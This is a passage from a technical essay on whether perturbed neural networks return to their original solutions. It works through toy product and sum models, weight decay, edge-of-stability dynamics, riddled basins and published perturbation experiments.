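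The network again outputs x for every x, including new inputs, but 36 percent of the original displacement in its weights remains. The quadratic approximation predicts a nearby end point of (1.05, 0.95), because the curvature at (1, 1) is 2 along the direction (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1).

### A flat direction that does

The sum model f = ax₁ + bx₂, the two-weight example from the discussion of loss barriers, behaves differently. Its training inputs all have x₁ = x₂, and the correct output is x₁. Suppose training has reached (a, b) = (1, 0) and a perturbation moves the weights to (1.2, −0.5).

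On the example x₁ = x₂ = 1, the output is now 0.7 when it should be 1. Both weights receive the same gradient, so training raises each by 0.15, until they add up to 1 at (1.35, −0.35).

The retrained network is exactly right on every input like those it was trained on. But for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the unperturbed network, which training left unchanged, outputs 1, while the retrained network outputs 1.35. Retraining made this error worse, raising the output from 1.2 just after the perturbation to 1.35.

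Over many random perturbations, retraining helps only partly. When each weight receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and two outputs count as the same if they differ by at most 0.1, basin stability after retraining is 1 on familiar inputs. On the new input (1, 0) it is 0.84, compared with 0.68 without retraining. With noise five times as large, it is still 1 on familiar inputs but only 0.22 on the new input.

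### Training restores what its data constrain

Both models have one flat direction, (1, −1), and the gradient of the output explains why only one of them recovers its behaviour. Let g(x) be the gradient of the network's output on input x with respect to its weights. Moving the weights a small distance ε along a direction v changes that output by about ε g(x)·v. If the network fits every training example exactly and the loss is half the squared error, the curvature along v is the average of (g(x)·v)² over those examples. Zero curvature therefore means that moving along v leaves every training output unchanged to first order, but outputs on other inputs may still change.

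In the product model at (1, 1), g(x) = (x, x), which is perpendicular to (1, −1) for every x. In the sum model, g(x) = (x₁, x₂), which is perpendicular to (1, −1) only when x₁ = x₂. Training restores only what its data constrain, which in the sum model is just a + b.

The data also determine the speed of the return. If one training example in a thousand were x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 with the answer 1, the curvature along (1, −1) would be about 0.0005 instead of 0. Training would then correct the sum model, but at a step size of 0.1 the error would take nearly 14,000 steps to halve, so a short fine-tuning run would barely reduce it. For a real network, this suggests that behaviour will return on a new input if that input relies on the same combinations of weights as common training examples do. It should return slowly if only rare examples rely on them, and perhaps never if none do.

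*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) describes a model closely related to the sum model. It is a linear network with a hidden layer, and one of its inputs never varies during training. The weights attached to that input and the bias (the constant added in each neuron) receive equal gradients, so the difference between them does not change.

In the product model, a² − b² is conserved because of a symmetry of the network. Multiplying a by any nonzero number and dividing b by the same number leaves the function unchanged, whatever the data. The conservation of a − b in the sum model depends instead on the data, and it fails if x₁ and x₂ differ in any example.

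*Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) proves that, for some standard linear and ReLU networks, the list of known conservation laws that hold regardless of the dataset is complete. In a ReLU network, where a neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative, each hidden neuron conserves the squared length of its incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) tests these laws in a network that reads handwritten digits, with 512 neurons in its first hidden layer, and finds that they hold almost perfectly even at fairly large step sizes. No exact law holds when gradient descent uses momentum, a common addition that carries over part of each previous step.

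These symmetry laws explain why the weights needn't recover. But they are little help in predicting behaviour on new inputs, which depends on quantities such as a − b that have to be worked out separately for each dataset.

### Training noise

Ordinary training is noisier than gradient flow. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) reports that a network's weights keep moving long after its performance levels off, and that the distance they travel grows as a power of the number of training steps. Its theory matches measurements on ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained on ImageNet photographs. Because an unperturbed network also drifts, we should expect some distance between its weights and those of a perturbed copy.

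In the product model, noise slowly undoes the change in the imbalance a² − b². Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, adds fresh random noise to the target at every step and shows that each step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²ρ², where η is the step size and ρ is the current error including the noise. With a step size of 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, his approximation implies that the imbalance of 0.23 halves in about 6,200 steps. The weights drift back towards (1, 1) even though the model's behaviour is already correct.

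In the sum model, the same noise doesn't help because it pushes both weights by the same amount, so a − b stays at 1.7. Changing the batch order doesn't help either, because every input has x₁ = x₂. Random alterations to the inputs would help only if they changed x₁ and x₂ separately and kept x₁ as the correct answer, which amounts to adding the missing examples.

In a larger network, the gradients g(x) change as the weights change, so noise can move the weights along a curved set of solutions, and the network's behaviour on new inputs may change as they move.

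### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. For plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding (k/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where k is a small constant and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This term gives every flat direction a curvature of about k. With k = 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, a displacement along a flat direction of the sum model halves about every 700 steps.

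In the product model, a² − b² now decays to zero, and both the perturbed network and its twin approach (0.995, 0.995). They compute the same function, with outputs 1 percent too small.

In the sum model, both copies approach (0.4975, 0.4975), so they end up agreeing on every input and the perturbed network passes the comparison with its twin. But for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both output about 0.5, where the original network gave 1. Weight decay has made the copies agree by erasing the original behaviour from both. Here an experimenter should also keep a copy from before the perturbation, because the twin alone would make the result look like a success. If the original training had used the same weight decay for long enough, the network would already have been at (0.4975, 0.4975) when it was perturbed, and it would have returned to its original behaviour.

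*Minnorm training* (2018) demonstrates the same effect in deep linear networks. Its training method shrinks the weights in the frozen subspace, so the error on new inputs no longer depends on the size of the starting weights. The guarantees are weaker for nonlinear networks. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (Wang and Kevrekidis, 2026) proves for a broad class of networks that gradient descent with weight decay reaches a neighbourhood of the weights that minimise the training loss. Many different sets of weights may minimise it, and the theorem doesn't determine whether a perturbed network and its twin end up near the same ones.

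### Large step sizes

In the quadratic approximation, training diverges if any curvature exceeds 2/η. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that when every step uses the whole training set, the largest curvature in real networks tends to rise to about 2/η and hover there while the loss keeps falling. They named this the edge of stability, and *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that they documented it across architectures, datasets and loss functions. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) attributes it to a self-stabilising mechanism that a quadratic loss lacks. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reviews how momentum, batch size and preconditioning (a separate rescaling of the step in each direction) shift the limit.

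The product model contains such a mechanism. Its curvature across the line of solutions is a² + b², so (1, 1) and (5, 0.2) compute the same function with curvatures of 2 and about 25. At a step size of 0.1, training is stable only up to a curvature of 20, so it cannot stay at (5, 0.2). *Product-Stability* (2026) notes that, for losses of this form, gradient descent moves away from a minimum that is too sharp even if it starts arbitrarily close to it.

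Hofmann shows that the error then grows and changes sign at every step. Each swing reduces a² − b², until the curvature falls back below the limit and the oscillation dies out. Starting near (5, 0.2) with an output error of 0.1, the update rule takes about 15 steps to settle near (3.6, 0.28), where the curvature is about 13. The function returns, but the output error first climbs to about 4.

Even with large steps, training the sum model doesn't undo a perturbation to a − b. The curvature is the same everywhere, so training either converges along the direction (1, 1) or diverges, and a − b doesn't change in either case.

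The quadratic approximation also can't determine how far a network can be pushed before it fails to return. For the product model with equal weights, a = b = s, Hofmann gives the exact answer. As long as the step size is below 1, training returns to a solution from almost any starting point with

|s| < √(1 + 2/η)

At a step size of 0.1 the limit is about 4.58, and at 0.5 it is about 2.24. Both step sizes satisfy the linear stability condition at (1, 1), but the basin at the larger one is about half as wide. A network can also overshoot. At a step size of 0.5, after a push from (1, 1) to (1.8, 1.8), the next step takes the weights past zero and training settles at (−1, −1), which happens to compute the same function. Near the outer limit, starting points that lead to (1, 1) and to (−1, −1) alternate in ever thinner bands. This pattern is far more regular than the riddled basins that some researchers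 expect in deep learning.

### Basin volume

Researchers have also tried to describe basins by their volume. In the quadratic approximation, the weights whose loss lies within T of the minimum form an ellipsoid. Its radius along a direction of curvature c is √(2T/c), so for d weights the volume is

V = V_d (2T)^(d/2) / √(det H)

where V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 and det H is the product of all the curvatures. For T = 0.001, the radius is 0.02 along a direction of curvature 5 and 1.41 along one of curvature 0.001. Along a flat direction it is infinite. A single zero curvature makes det H zero and the volume infinite, so the formula is useless for networks with flat directions. Simply leaving those directions out would ignore the largest part of the region.

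Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, fix the definition by bounding the region by behaviour instead of loss. A set of weights belongs to the region if the network's output probabilities stay close to those of the trained network all along the straight line between those weights and the trained ones. They measure closeness by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over a set of inputs. In the sum model, this bounds the region along the flat direction, provided the inputs include some with x₁ ≠ x₂.

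Requiring similar behaviour does not always bound the region. In experiments with images of handwritten digits, some pixels were never used, so the weights attached to them could take any value. The local volume therefore also weights the region by the Gaussian distribution from which training draws its starting weights. It is the probability that a freshly initialised network would already behave like the trained one.

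To estimate the region's volume, they pick random directions, search along each one for the distance r at which the divergence reaches a cutoff, and, in the unweighted version, average rⁿ for a network with n weights. The estimate is correct on average but almost always far too low, because random sampling hardly ever finds the longest directions. With only 1,000 weights, a direction in which the region extends twice as far counts about 10³⁰¹ times as much. They sample flatter directions more often and correct for doing so, which raises the estimates a great deal. This method is very unlikely to overestimate the volume, so a higher estimate is a better one, but they say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volume.

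For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. Comparisons between networks are more informative. Local volume shrank as Pythia trained. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier to do well on its training photographs but badly on a separate set. By the end of training, it had a smaller local volume than a normally trained classifier. This fits the idea that networks that generalise well occupy more of weight space.

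These volumes and the smoothing bound for language models concern tolerance, because nobody retrains the perturbed networks. Scherlis and Belrose suggest also estimating the probability that starting weights lead to a given behaviour after training. That would be basin stability in the full sense, with the starting distribution supplying the perturbations.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, studies models in which many different weights give the same function. It replaces the size of the low-loss region with the rate at which the region shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the coefficient λ at a minimum by

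V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

as ε goes to zero, where V(ε) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. (In some cases the formula has an extra logarithmic factor.) If all d directions are curved, λ = d/2. Flat directions make it smaller. For the loss w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, so halving the tolerance halves the volume. For w₁²w₂⁴ it is 1/4, and halving the tolerance leaves 84 percent of the volume.

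The coefficient gives a prediction of where a perturbed network might drift. In Bayesian learning, which weighs all possible weights by how well they explain the data, a region with loss L and coefficient λ is more probable when nL + λ log n is lower, roughly, where n is the number of examples. With 50,000 examples, lowering λ by 10 raises a region's probability as much as lowering its loss by about 0.002. If two solutions have equal loss, the flatter one is more probable. Lau and colleagues found a similar tendency in ordinary training of ResNet-18, where higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates of λ. But *Math for AI safety* (2026) cautions that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning and doesn't apply directly to gradient descent on small batches.

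Even an exact λ would not show whether behaviour returns on new inputs. The coefficient λ is 1/2 for both the product model and the sum model, since each has one curved direction and one flat one. It depends on the loss over the data, and moving along the flat direction leaves that loss unchanged whether or not it changes behaviour on new inputs.

Lau and colleagues estimate λ by moving the weights around the solution with gradient steps, added noise and a pull back towards the starting point. They measure the average rise in loss and multiply it by n/log n, where n is the number of examples. With 50,000 examples, an average rise of 0.02 gives an estimate of about 92. The procedure resembles a perturbation experiment, but it records the loss during the disturbance rather than the behaviour afterwards. The estimator applies best to finished networks. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise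 Development in Transformers* (2024) uses it throughout training, but acknowledges that the coefficient is defined only at local minima.

Estimates of the coefficient can also be imprecise. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports 157 ± 57 for a whole small network and 147 ± 2 for a single block of it. An experimenter might want to isolate how a flat direction such as a dead neuron affects behaviour, but the paper's estimate for one dead neuron was negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient.

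## The argument that training outcomes have riddled basins

The quadratic theory assumes that a solution has some neighbourhood from which training leads back to it or to the flat set of solutions around it. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, argue that solutions in deep networks may have no such neighbourhood. (This is a retitled revision of the paper on riddled basins mentioned in the opening section.) In a riddled basin, every point has points arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different outcome. If training outcomes have riddled basins, no perturbation is small enough to guarantee a return.

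### From symmetry to riddled basins

The argument starts from symmetry. Ly and Gong's smallest model has two hidden neurons and four weights. Neuron 1 has an incoming weight u₁ and an outgoing weight v₁, neuron 2 has u₂ and v₂, and the output is

f(x) = v₁σ(u₁x) + v₂σ(u₂x)

where σ is an odd function, meaning that σ(−z) = −σ(z). If the two neurons start with the same weights, they compute the same thing and receive the same gradient, so every training step changes them equally and they stay identical. The points with u₁ = u₂ and v₁ = v₂ therefore form a plane in the four-dimensional weight space that training can enter but not leave. Mathematicians call it an invariant subspace. Because σ is odd, there is a second such plane where the two neurons' weights are exact opposites. Larger networks have a great many invariant subspaces, including one for each neuron whose weights are all zero, since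 that neuron's gradient is zero too.

The argument also requires chaos inside the plane. At a large learning rate, the weights keep moving irregularly within a bounded region, called the attractor, instead of settling at a point. Two paths that start close together separate exponentially.

The attractor also has to pull in weights from outside the plane, but unreliably. As in the quadratic approximation, each step multiplies a small displacement out of the plane by about 1 − ηc, where c is now the curvature in that direction. The displacement shrinks on average over the attractor, but it grows at some points, where the curvature is negative or above 2/η. If it grows by half at each step near such a point, a path that spends 20 steps in a row there magnifies its displacement more than 3,000 times. The path may then end up at another attractor, if there is one.

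Motion on the attractor is chaotic, so close to any starting point near the attractor there are others whose paths later pass near one of these unstable points. Each group of such starting points makes a hole in the basin, and every point in the basin has holes arbitrarily close to it. The basin still has positive volume, so a random starting point has a nonzero probability of landing in it.

In the four-weight model, this behavior depends on the learning rate. Ly and Gong find no riddling at a rate of 0.1, a mixture of solid and riddled regions at 1, and true riddling at 2.7, where some starting points in the holes lead to weights that grow without limit. At a rate of 3, the chaotic motion is temporary.

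### The uncertainty exponent

Kolen and Pollack found intricate basins in an early study of neural network training. They trained tiny networks to learn "or" from a fine grid of starting weights and mapped the results. When they magnified one part of the map about 12,500 times, they still found a mosaic of different final networks. They attributed this to the combination of finite training steps and the many equivalent solutions that differ only by swapped hidden units.

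Ly and Gong argue that riddling is worse than an ordinary fractal boundary. A boundary of the ordinary kind has no volume, so nearly every starting point has a solid neighbourhood of its own, and a precise enough measurement of the starting weights settles the outcome. To see how much precision helps, let f(ε) be the chance that two starting points within a distance of about ε reach different outcomes. In many systems

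f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

where φ is the uncertainty exponent. For a smooth boundary φ is 1, so a perturbation half as large is half as likely to change the outcome. In general, halving the chance requires shrinking the perturbation by a factor of

2^(1/φ)

For the four-weight model at a learning rate of 2.7, Ly and Gong obtain an exponent of about 0.080 by training 10,000 pairs of networks at each perturbation size. With this exponent, halving the chance of a different outcome requires a perturbation 2^12.5, or about 5,800, times smaller. Cutting the chance to a tenth requires one about three trillion times smaller.

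However, a riddled basin can still have high basin stability. Riddling rules out a value of exactly 1 but allows values such as 0.999. As long as the exponent is above zero, f(ε) still approaches zero as ε shrinks. Lebesgue's density theorem also implies that, for almost every point in a basin of positive volume, the fraction of a ball around the point that lies in the same basin approaches 1 as the ball shrinks.

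### The test on a deep network

To look for riddling in a deeper network, Ly and Gong trained VGG-12, a 12-layer image classifier reduced to 12,036 weights, to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Its neurons used tanh, an odd function. They deliberately mislabelled half of the training images, partly because label noise makes the weights of some neurons shrink towards zero faster. After 30 passes through the data, they recorded which neurons had vanished and treated each combination of vanished neurons as a separate outcome.

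Researchers trained from a 255 × 255 grid of starting points, all in a single plane through weight space, and the runs reached 1,772 different destinations. They then chose one starting point and drew others at random from smaller and smaller cubes around it. Every run used the same batches in the same order, on hardware that gives identical results when a run is repeated. The chance that a pair of runs reached different destinations scaled as the size of the perturbation raised to the power 0.000 ± 0.002, so shrinking the perturbation had no measurable effect on that chance. Even when they flipped only the last bit of a weight, the smallest change the computer can represent, 47.7 percent of pairs reached different destinations. This implies that the most common destination attracted between 52 and 72 percent of these runs.

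Ly and Gong also found that test accuracy varied by similar amounts across 100 runs of each kind, whether they flipped one bit, added larger random noise, or drew entirely new starting weights. They note that this agrees with earlier studies of variability between training runs, including one by Summers and Dinneen from 2021.

The set-up is unusual in ways that favour this result. Label noise encourages neurons to vanish, and Ly and Gong removed the bias terms that neurons normally have, which creates an extra symmetry. The destinations are also not quite final, since more neurons can vanish with further training. Label noise is not essential, however, because the exponent was near zero (−0.003 ± 0.007) with correct labels.

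### Whether the networks behave differently

The destinations are defined by weights, so networks at different destinations may still behave the same. For example, two networks that have lost different neurons from the same layer may compute the same function with the remaining neurons in a different order. Except where all the weights shrank to zero and left the network guessing, networks trained across the grid averaged 97.6 percent test accuracy, with a spread of only 0.5 points. If we define the outcome as "classifies digits well", almost all of the 1,772 intertwined basins merge into one. Kolen and Pollack took a similar view of their own maps, and thought the sensitivity meant "nothing at all" for engineering purposes, "where only the solution matters".

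Networks with equal accuracy can still make different mistakes. Ly and Gong also measured how often networks disagreed on individual inputs. Pairs of VGG-12 networks trained with label noise disagreed on about 2.9 percent of inputs, however small the perturbation. The corresponding exponent was 0.00 ± 0.01, and 32 measures of similarity, including CKA, gave consistent results.

Two networks that each classify 97.6 percent of the images correctly can disagree on at most 4.8 percent of them. Disagreement on 2.9 percent therefore means that they share some of their mistakes, but far from all. This counts against a strict version of the hypothesis in which even the mistakes must match.

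Whether this result counts against a version of the claim that allows for ordinary variation between runs depends on how much unperturbed networks disagree when only their batch order differs. If networks trained from new starting weights also disagree on about 2.9 percent of inputs, then a perturbed network behaves no more like its unperturbed counterpart than a separately initialized network does. The accuracy comparison suggests this, because new starting weights affected accuracy no more than a flipped bit did, but it does not measure disagreement on individual inputs.

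Ly and Gong repeated the test with correct labels and with BERT, which they fine-tuned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The table shows the average disagreement between two networks that started almost identical.

| Network and task | At the larger learning rate | At a much smaller learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-12, digits with correct labels | 3.5% (rate 0.1) | 0.4% (rate 0.001) |
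| BERT, film reviews | 27% (rate 0.00005) | 0.1% (rate 0.0000001) |

The BERT figure of 27 percent is surprising because Ly and Gong call that learning rate near-optimal, but it may not reflect successful fine-tuning. The task has only two possible answers, so when two networks disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Their average error must therefore be at least 13.5 percent, which is high for BERT on this task. Some of the runs may have failed to learn the task, in which case the average combines small disagreements between good networks with large ones between good and failed networks.

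The low figures in the last column also need careful interpretation. BERT's smaller learning rate is 500 times lower than its larger one, so the weights hardly move, and two copies that start almost identical stay that way. This is closer to tolerating a perturbation than to returning from it. Ly and Gong report that smaller learning rates generally made outcomes reproducible but training worse. They found this trade-off in most of the configurations they tested, though not in VGG-12 with correct labels.

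None of these comparisons used diagnostic inputs, on which disagreement could be much higher than 3 percent.

### Could ordinary chaos explain the result?

An exponent near zero is weaker evidence for riddling than it looks, because chaos early in training could also produce it. Danovski and colleagues measured how fast nearby training paths separate in their 83-weight iris network. At a learning rate of 1, the distance between paths initially grew exponentially for many starting points, at an average rate of about 0.33 per step, which is a factor of e^0.33, or about 1.4, each step.

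At that rate, a difference of 10⁻⁸ grows to 1 in about 56 steps, and a difference a million times smaller needs only 42 more. Ly and Gong's VGG-12 runs lasted about 14,000 steps. If training paths in those runs separate at a similar rate, all the perturbations will reach full size long before training ends, and their initial size will hardly affect where the network ends up. The exponent would then be close to zero even if every finished network were in a solid basin. Ly and Gong acknowledge some of this uncertainty, describing their deep-network results as consistent with riddling and riddling as a "candidate organizing principle".

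Weights can also end up apart without chaos. At a learning rate of 0.01, Danovski and colleagues found that copies of the iris network drifted apart slowly, not exponentially, for perturbations from 10⁻² down to 10⁻¹⁴, while their loss curves coincided. Random drift along flat directions did not fit the way individual weights moved. The researchers thought the loss function was a more plausible cause, because the loss keeps falling as outputs grow, even after the network has learned the right answers. Each copy therefore keeps increasing its weights, but in a different direction.

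*Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2026) derives the exact critical step size for scalar factorisation, the problem that the product model solves. Near that limit, arbitrarily small changes to the starting weights can substantially change the outcome, whereas training at smaller step sizes is stable. The paper also reports chaos in deep ReLU networks trained on real data. This supports the claim that large steps make outcomes unpredictable, but it does not replicate the deep-network test for riddling, and nobody appears to have published a replication.

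Two further experiments could separate riddling from early chaos. One is to change a network's symmetries, because riddling as Ly and Gong describe it requires competing attractors in invariant subspaces. If riddling is the cause, two networks with similar instability but different symmetries should differ in how reproducible their training outcomes are. Ly and Gong cite work in which removing symmetries made outcomes depend less on the starting weights, though the shape of the resulting basins is unknown. The other experiment is to perturb a network late in training, which the basin stability hypothesis is also about.

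### Perturbing a network that has already trained

Most of Ly and Gong's tests perturb the starting weights, so they show how fragile the whole training path is. A trained network may be much closer to its attractor. In the riddled system that Schultz and colleagues studied, the share of nearby points belonging to an attractor's own basin approaches 1 close to the attractor, though some nearby points still lead elsewhere. A well-trained network should then almost always return to its attractor after a small perturbation.

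Ly and Gong use the same geometry to explain why networks become less sensitive to perturbations as training goes on, which Kwok and colleagues also found. They argue that riddling also explains why the sensitivity never quite disappears. They contrast this with a basin without holes, where sensitivity is zero near the attractor because the weights return to it after every small perturbation.

Flat directions offer a simpler explanation for the remaining sensitivity. In the sum model, a push along the flat direction never decays and changes the output on new inputs, even though the basin has no holes. Danovski and colleagues' results for perturbations late in training seem to fit this explanation better. After 4,000 training steps at a learning rate of 0.01, they displaced each weight of the iris network by up to 10⁻⁸. The distance to the unperturbed copy mostly stayed level or shrank slowly,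 and only occasionally grew. They suggest that the distance decays along some directions and stays constant along flat ones, although slow movement near a saddle point could also explain these results.

The BERT experiment may be an exception to the pattern of early perturbations, since its reference point was the model's "final state". If that means the end of fine-tuning, tiny perturbations of a finished network led to an average disagreement of 27 percent after more training. That would be serious evidence against the hypothesis, at least at that learning rate. If it means the end of pre-training, the result concerns the start of fine-tuning.

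### Estimating basin stability when basins are riddled

Riddling would also make basin stability harder to measure, because a computer rounds every number and a rounding error can move a run into a different basin. Schultz and colleagues tested this by repeating basin stability estimates with fewer and fewer significant digits.

The first system was a driven pendulum with four main attractors and fractal boundaries between their basins. Changing the numerical precision sent some individual runs to a different attractor, but the estimates of basin stability, each from 1,000 starting states, mostly stayed within one standard error of the estimate made at the highest precision. Presumably rounding moved about as many runs into each basin as out of it.

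The second system was a simple mathematical map with three attractors whose riddled basins are completely intermingled. Here the estimates varied by up to 50 percent from the most precise value, with no consistent trend as precision increased. In a smaller region that contained no attractor, they varied by up to about 20 percent. They stayed almost entirely within one standard error only in a region close to one of the attractors.

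Schultz and colleagues therefore recommend running the estimate at two levels of precision and comparing the difference with the sampling error. Suppose 184 of 200 perturbed networks return when training uses 32-bit numbers, and 174 return when it uses 16-bit numbers. The estimates are 0.92 and 0.87. The difference of 0.05 is well above the first estimate's standard error of 0.019, so that estimate is less reliable than its standard error suggests. With neural networks, low precision could also cause a gap like this by making training work less well, so comparing 32-bit with 64-bit numbers would be a cleaner check where there is enough compute.

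How much rounding matters also depends on what counts as the same outcome. If an experimenter defines return by which neurons vanish, a single flipped bit can change the outcome. A threshold on disagreement, set by the ordinary variation between runs, should be less sensitive to rounding because it can count many solutions with different vanished neurons as equivalent.

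## Experiments that perturb the weights and resume training

The direct way to test the hypothesis is to change a network's weights, resume training and see what solution it reaches. The theory predicts that the training loss will recover quickly, that much of the change to the weights will remain, and that behaviour on new inputs will return only as far as the training data constrain it. Experiments on real networks largely agree with the first two predictions, at least when the network has more weights than it needs. The third is harder to judge because few researchers have tested it.

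### Noise in an oversized network

In 2017, Liao and Poggio trained a small convolutional network (an image classifier that applies the same filters across the whole picture) on CIFAR-10. The network had 188,810 weights and only 50,000 training images, so it could fit every image. They trained it for 60 epochs, or passes through the data, on small random batches, then for another 400 epochs with the whole training set at every step to get it as close to a minimum as possible.

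Next they added Gaussian noise to every layer, with a standard deviation one tenth of the spread of that layer's weights, and trained for 200 more epochs. They did this four times each for the finished network, a copy saved after 5 epochs, and a copy saved after 30. Every retraining step used the whole training set, and the images never changed, so differences between the retrained copies came from the perturbation, not batch order.

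The copies of the finished network reached zero training error, but at four different sets of weights. They also made different mistakes. Liao and Poggio calculated how likely one copy was to be right about an image when another was right, and wrong when another was wrong. They concluded that the copies had become different models, "although a little similar". This counts against the stricter readings of the hypothesis, but Liao and Poggio did not compare these differences with the ordinary variation between training runs.

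They repeated the test with much smaller noise, 1 percent of the average weight size. The training error stayed at zero from the perturbation through 400 further epochs, so training had no errors to correct. The four copies still did not return to the same weights, which is what one would expect if the solution has flat directions.

Liao and Poggio trained another network from scratch, again with the whole training set at every step, and branched off perturbed copies at the start and after 10, 50 and 200 epochs. The noise was a quarter of the spread of each layer's weights. Later perturbations changed the final network less drastically, although it almost always ended up at least slightly different. Averaging the weights of two nearby networks gave a network about as good as either, and sometimes slightly better. They found a barrier of higher error between two networks only if the perturbation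 came at the very start or was very large.

From this they pictured the loss simply as a collection of basins with flat bottoms, where a small perturbation leaves the network in its basin and a large one moves it to another. They also considered a "basin-fractal", with walls inside the basins at every level of error, but found no such walls. This doesn't rule out the riddled basins that Ly and Gong propose, because those are basins of attraction, which depend on the training procedure as well as the loss.

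### Sign flips in a minimal network

Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, studied networks with almost no spare weights. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes or stays alive, a cell with exactly two keeps its state, and every other cell dies or stays dead. A network with 25 weights can apply this rule without error, and Springer and Kenyon worked out suitable values by hand.

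Training rarely finds such weights. Only 3 of 64 minimal networks with random starting weights learned the rule from a million example grids. More than half of the networks with three times as many filters learned it.

Springer and Kenyon tested sensitivity using one set of starting weights from which a minimal network had learned the rule. In each of 128 trials, they reversed the sign of one randomly chosen weight and then trained the network. About 20 percent of the networks failed to learn the rule. It took four to six reversed signs to make more than half fail. When they instead reversed one sign in the finished solution and resumed training, about 90 percent of the networks failed to relearn the rule.

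A network counted as successful only if it predicted every grid correctly, so success means that its behaviour recovered completely, including on new inputs. For one reversed sign, basin stability is therefore about 0.8 at the start of training and 0.1 for the finished solution, with standard errors of about 0.035 and 0.027. A finished network with one reversed sign was hardly more likely to succeed than a network with fresh random weights.

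The hand-built solution shows how changing the sign of one weight can do so much damage. Its first layer computes two numbers for each cell, a and b, and neither is ever negative. The next neuron outputs b − 10a, or zero if that is negative. If the weight on b changes sign, the expression becomes −b − 10a, which is never positive, so the neuron outputs zero for every grid. Its weights and those before it then receive no gradient. Only the constant added at the output can still change, so no amount of further training can repair the network. In a larger network, other neurons could compensate.

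Sign flips moved the starting weights and the converged weights by different amounts, which may explain why these results seem to contradict Liao and Poggio's finding that networks become less sensitive as training goes on. The starting weights came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so flipping the sign of one moved it by 1.6 on average. Springer and Kenyon report a mean of 0.270 and a standard deviation of −2.17 for the converged weights. A standard deviation can't be negative, so there is a mistake somewhere, but typical converged weights were probably around 2, and flipping the sign of one that size moves it by about 4.

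Smaller perturbations had the opposite pattern. Adding a random number between −0.25 and 0.25 to each starting weight made about 36 percent of the networks fail. Springer and Kenyon remark that such noise had little effect on the converged weights because those were so large. The converged solution may therefore tolerate small noise better than the starting weights do, but still fail after one sign is reversed.

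Liao and Poggio's oversized network regained zero training error, but it did not give the same answers as before. The minimal Life network seldom regained its accuracy, but whenever it did, it also behaved exactly as before, because only one rule is correct. The spare weights that make the loss easy to recover also allow many different solutions. A larger network may therefore do better on the weakest reading of the hypothesis and worse on the stronger ones. The evidence for this is only suggestive, since the two experiments differed in task and type of perturbation, and Springer and Kenyon applied their sign flips only to the minimal network.

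The signs of the weights seem to matter in larger networks too. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) describes tests on ResNet-20, an image classifier, with most of its weights pruned. Early in training, the experimenters shuffled the remaining weights within each layer and then resumed training. The network ended up performing better when they shuffled only among weights of the same sign than when they shuffled freely. The benefit was slight when they shuffled at step 500 and substantial at step 2,000.

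### How far unperturbed copies drift apart

To judge the effect of a perturbation, we need to know how much two runs would differ without one. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, using what other researchers call spawning experiments. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and trained each copy to the end with its own batch order and random image alterations. Then they measured the barrier between the two trained copies, using the error rate instead of the loss, and called the network stable if the barrier was below 2 percentage points.

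Only the smallest of the five standard image classifiers was stable from the start. For the other four, the error on the line between two copies made at the start rose to the level of random guessing, but all four became stable within the first fifth of training.

| Network | Images | Share of training before copies stay connected |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
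| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

These figures use errors on test images. On training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 was not stable at any point tested. Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the whole pattern. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run regardless of when each copy was made, and the barriers were the same.

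The stable copies were still far apart in weight space. Two copies of ResNet-20 made after 2,000 steps ended up separated by more than half the distance the network covers over all of training. For ResNet-50, the fraction was about a quarter. Yet every network on the line between two such copies was about as accurate as the copies.

More surprisingly, two full-sized networks with no barrier between them could classify images differently about as often as two with a large barrier. When Frankle and colleagues counted the images that two copies classified differently, the number was about the same for copies made at the start of training and copies made after the network had become stable.

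Pruned networks behaved differently. Copies of a pruned ResNet-20 made at the start of training each got about 11 percent of the 10,000 test images wrong. Two copies could therefore disagree on at most about 2,200 images, and they disagreed on about 1,100. Copies made once the network was stable each got 8.5 percent wrong and disagreed on about 350 images out of a possible 1,700. Disagreement fell from 50 to 21 percent of its maximum.

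Pruned networks also matched the full network's accuracy only if they were stable. *Model Merging* (2026) still lists this link as one of the main lessons of this work. A full-sized network can reach the same accuracy on either side of a barrier. Networks with fewer weights seem to have fewer good solutions, which fits the contrast between Liao and Poggio's network and the minimal Life network.

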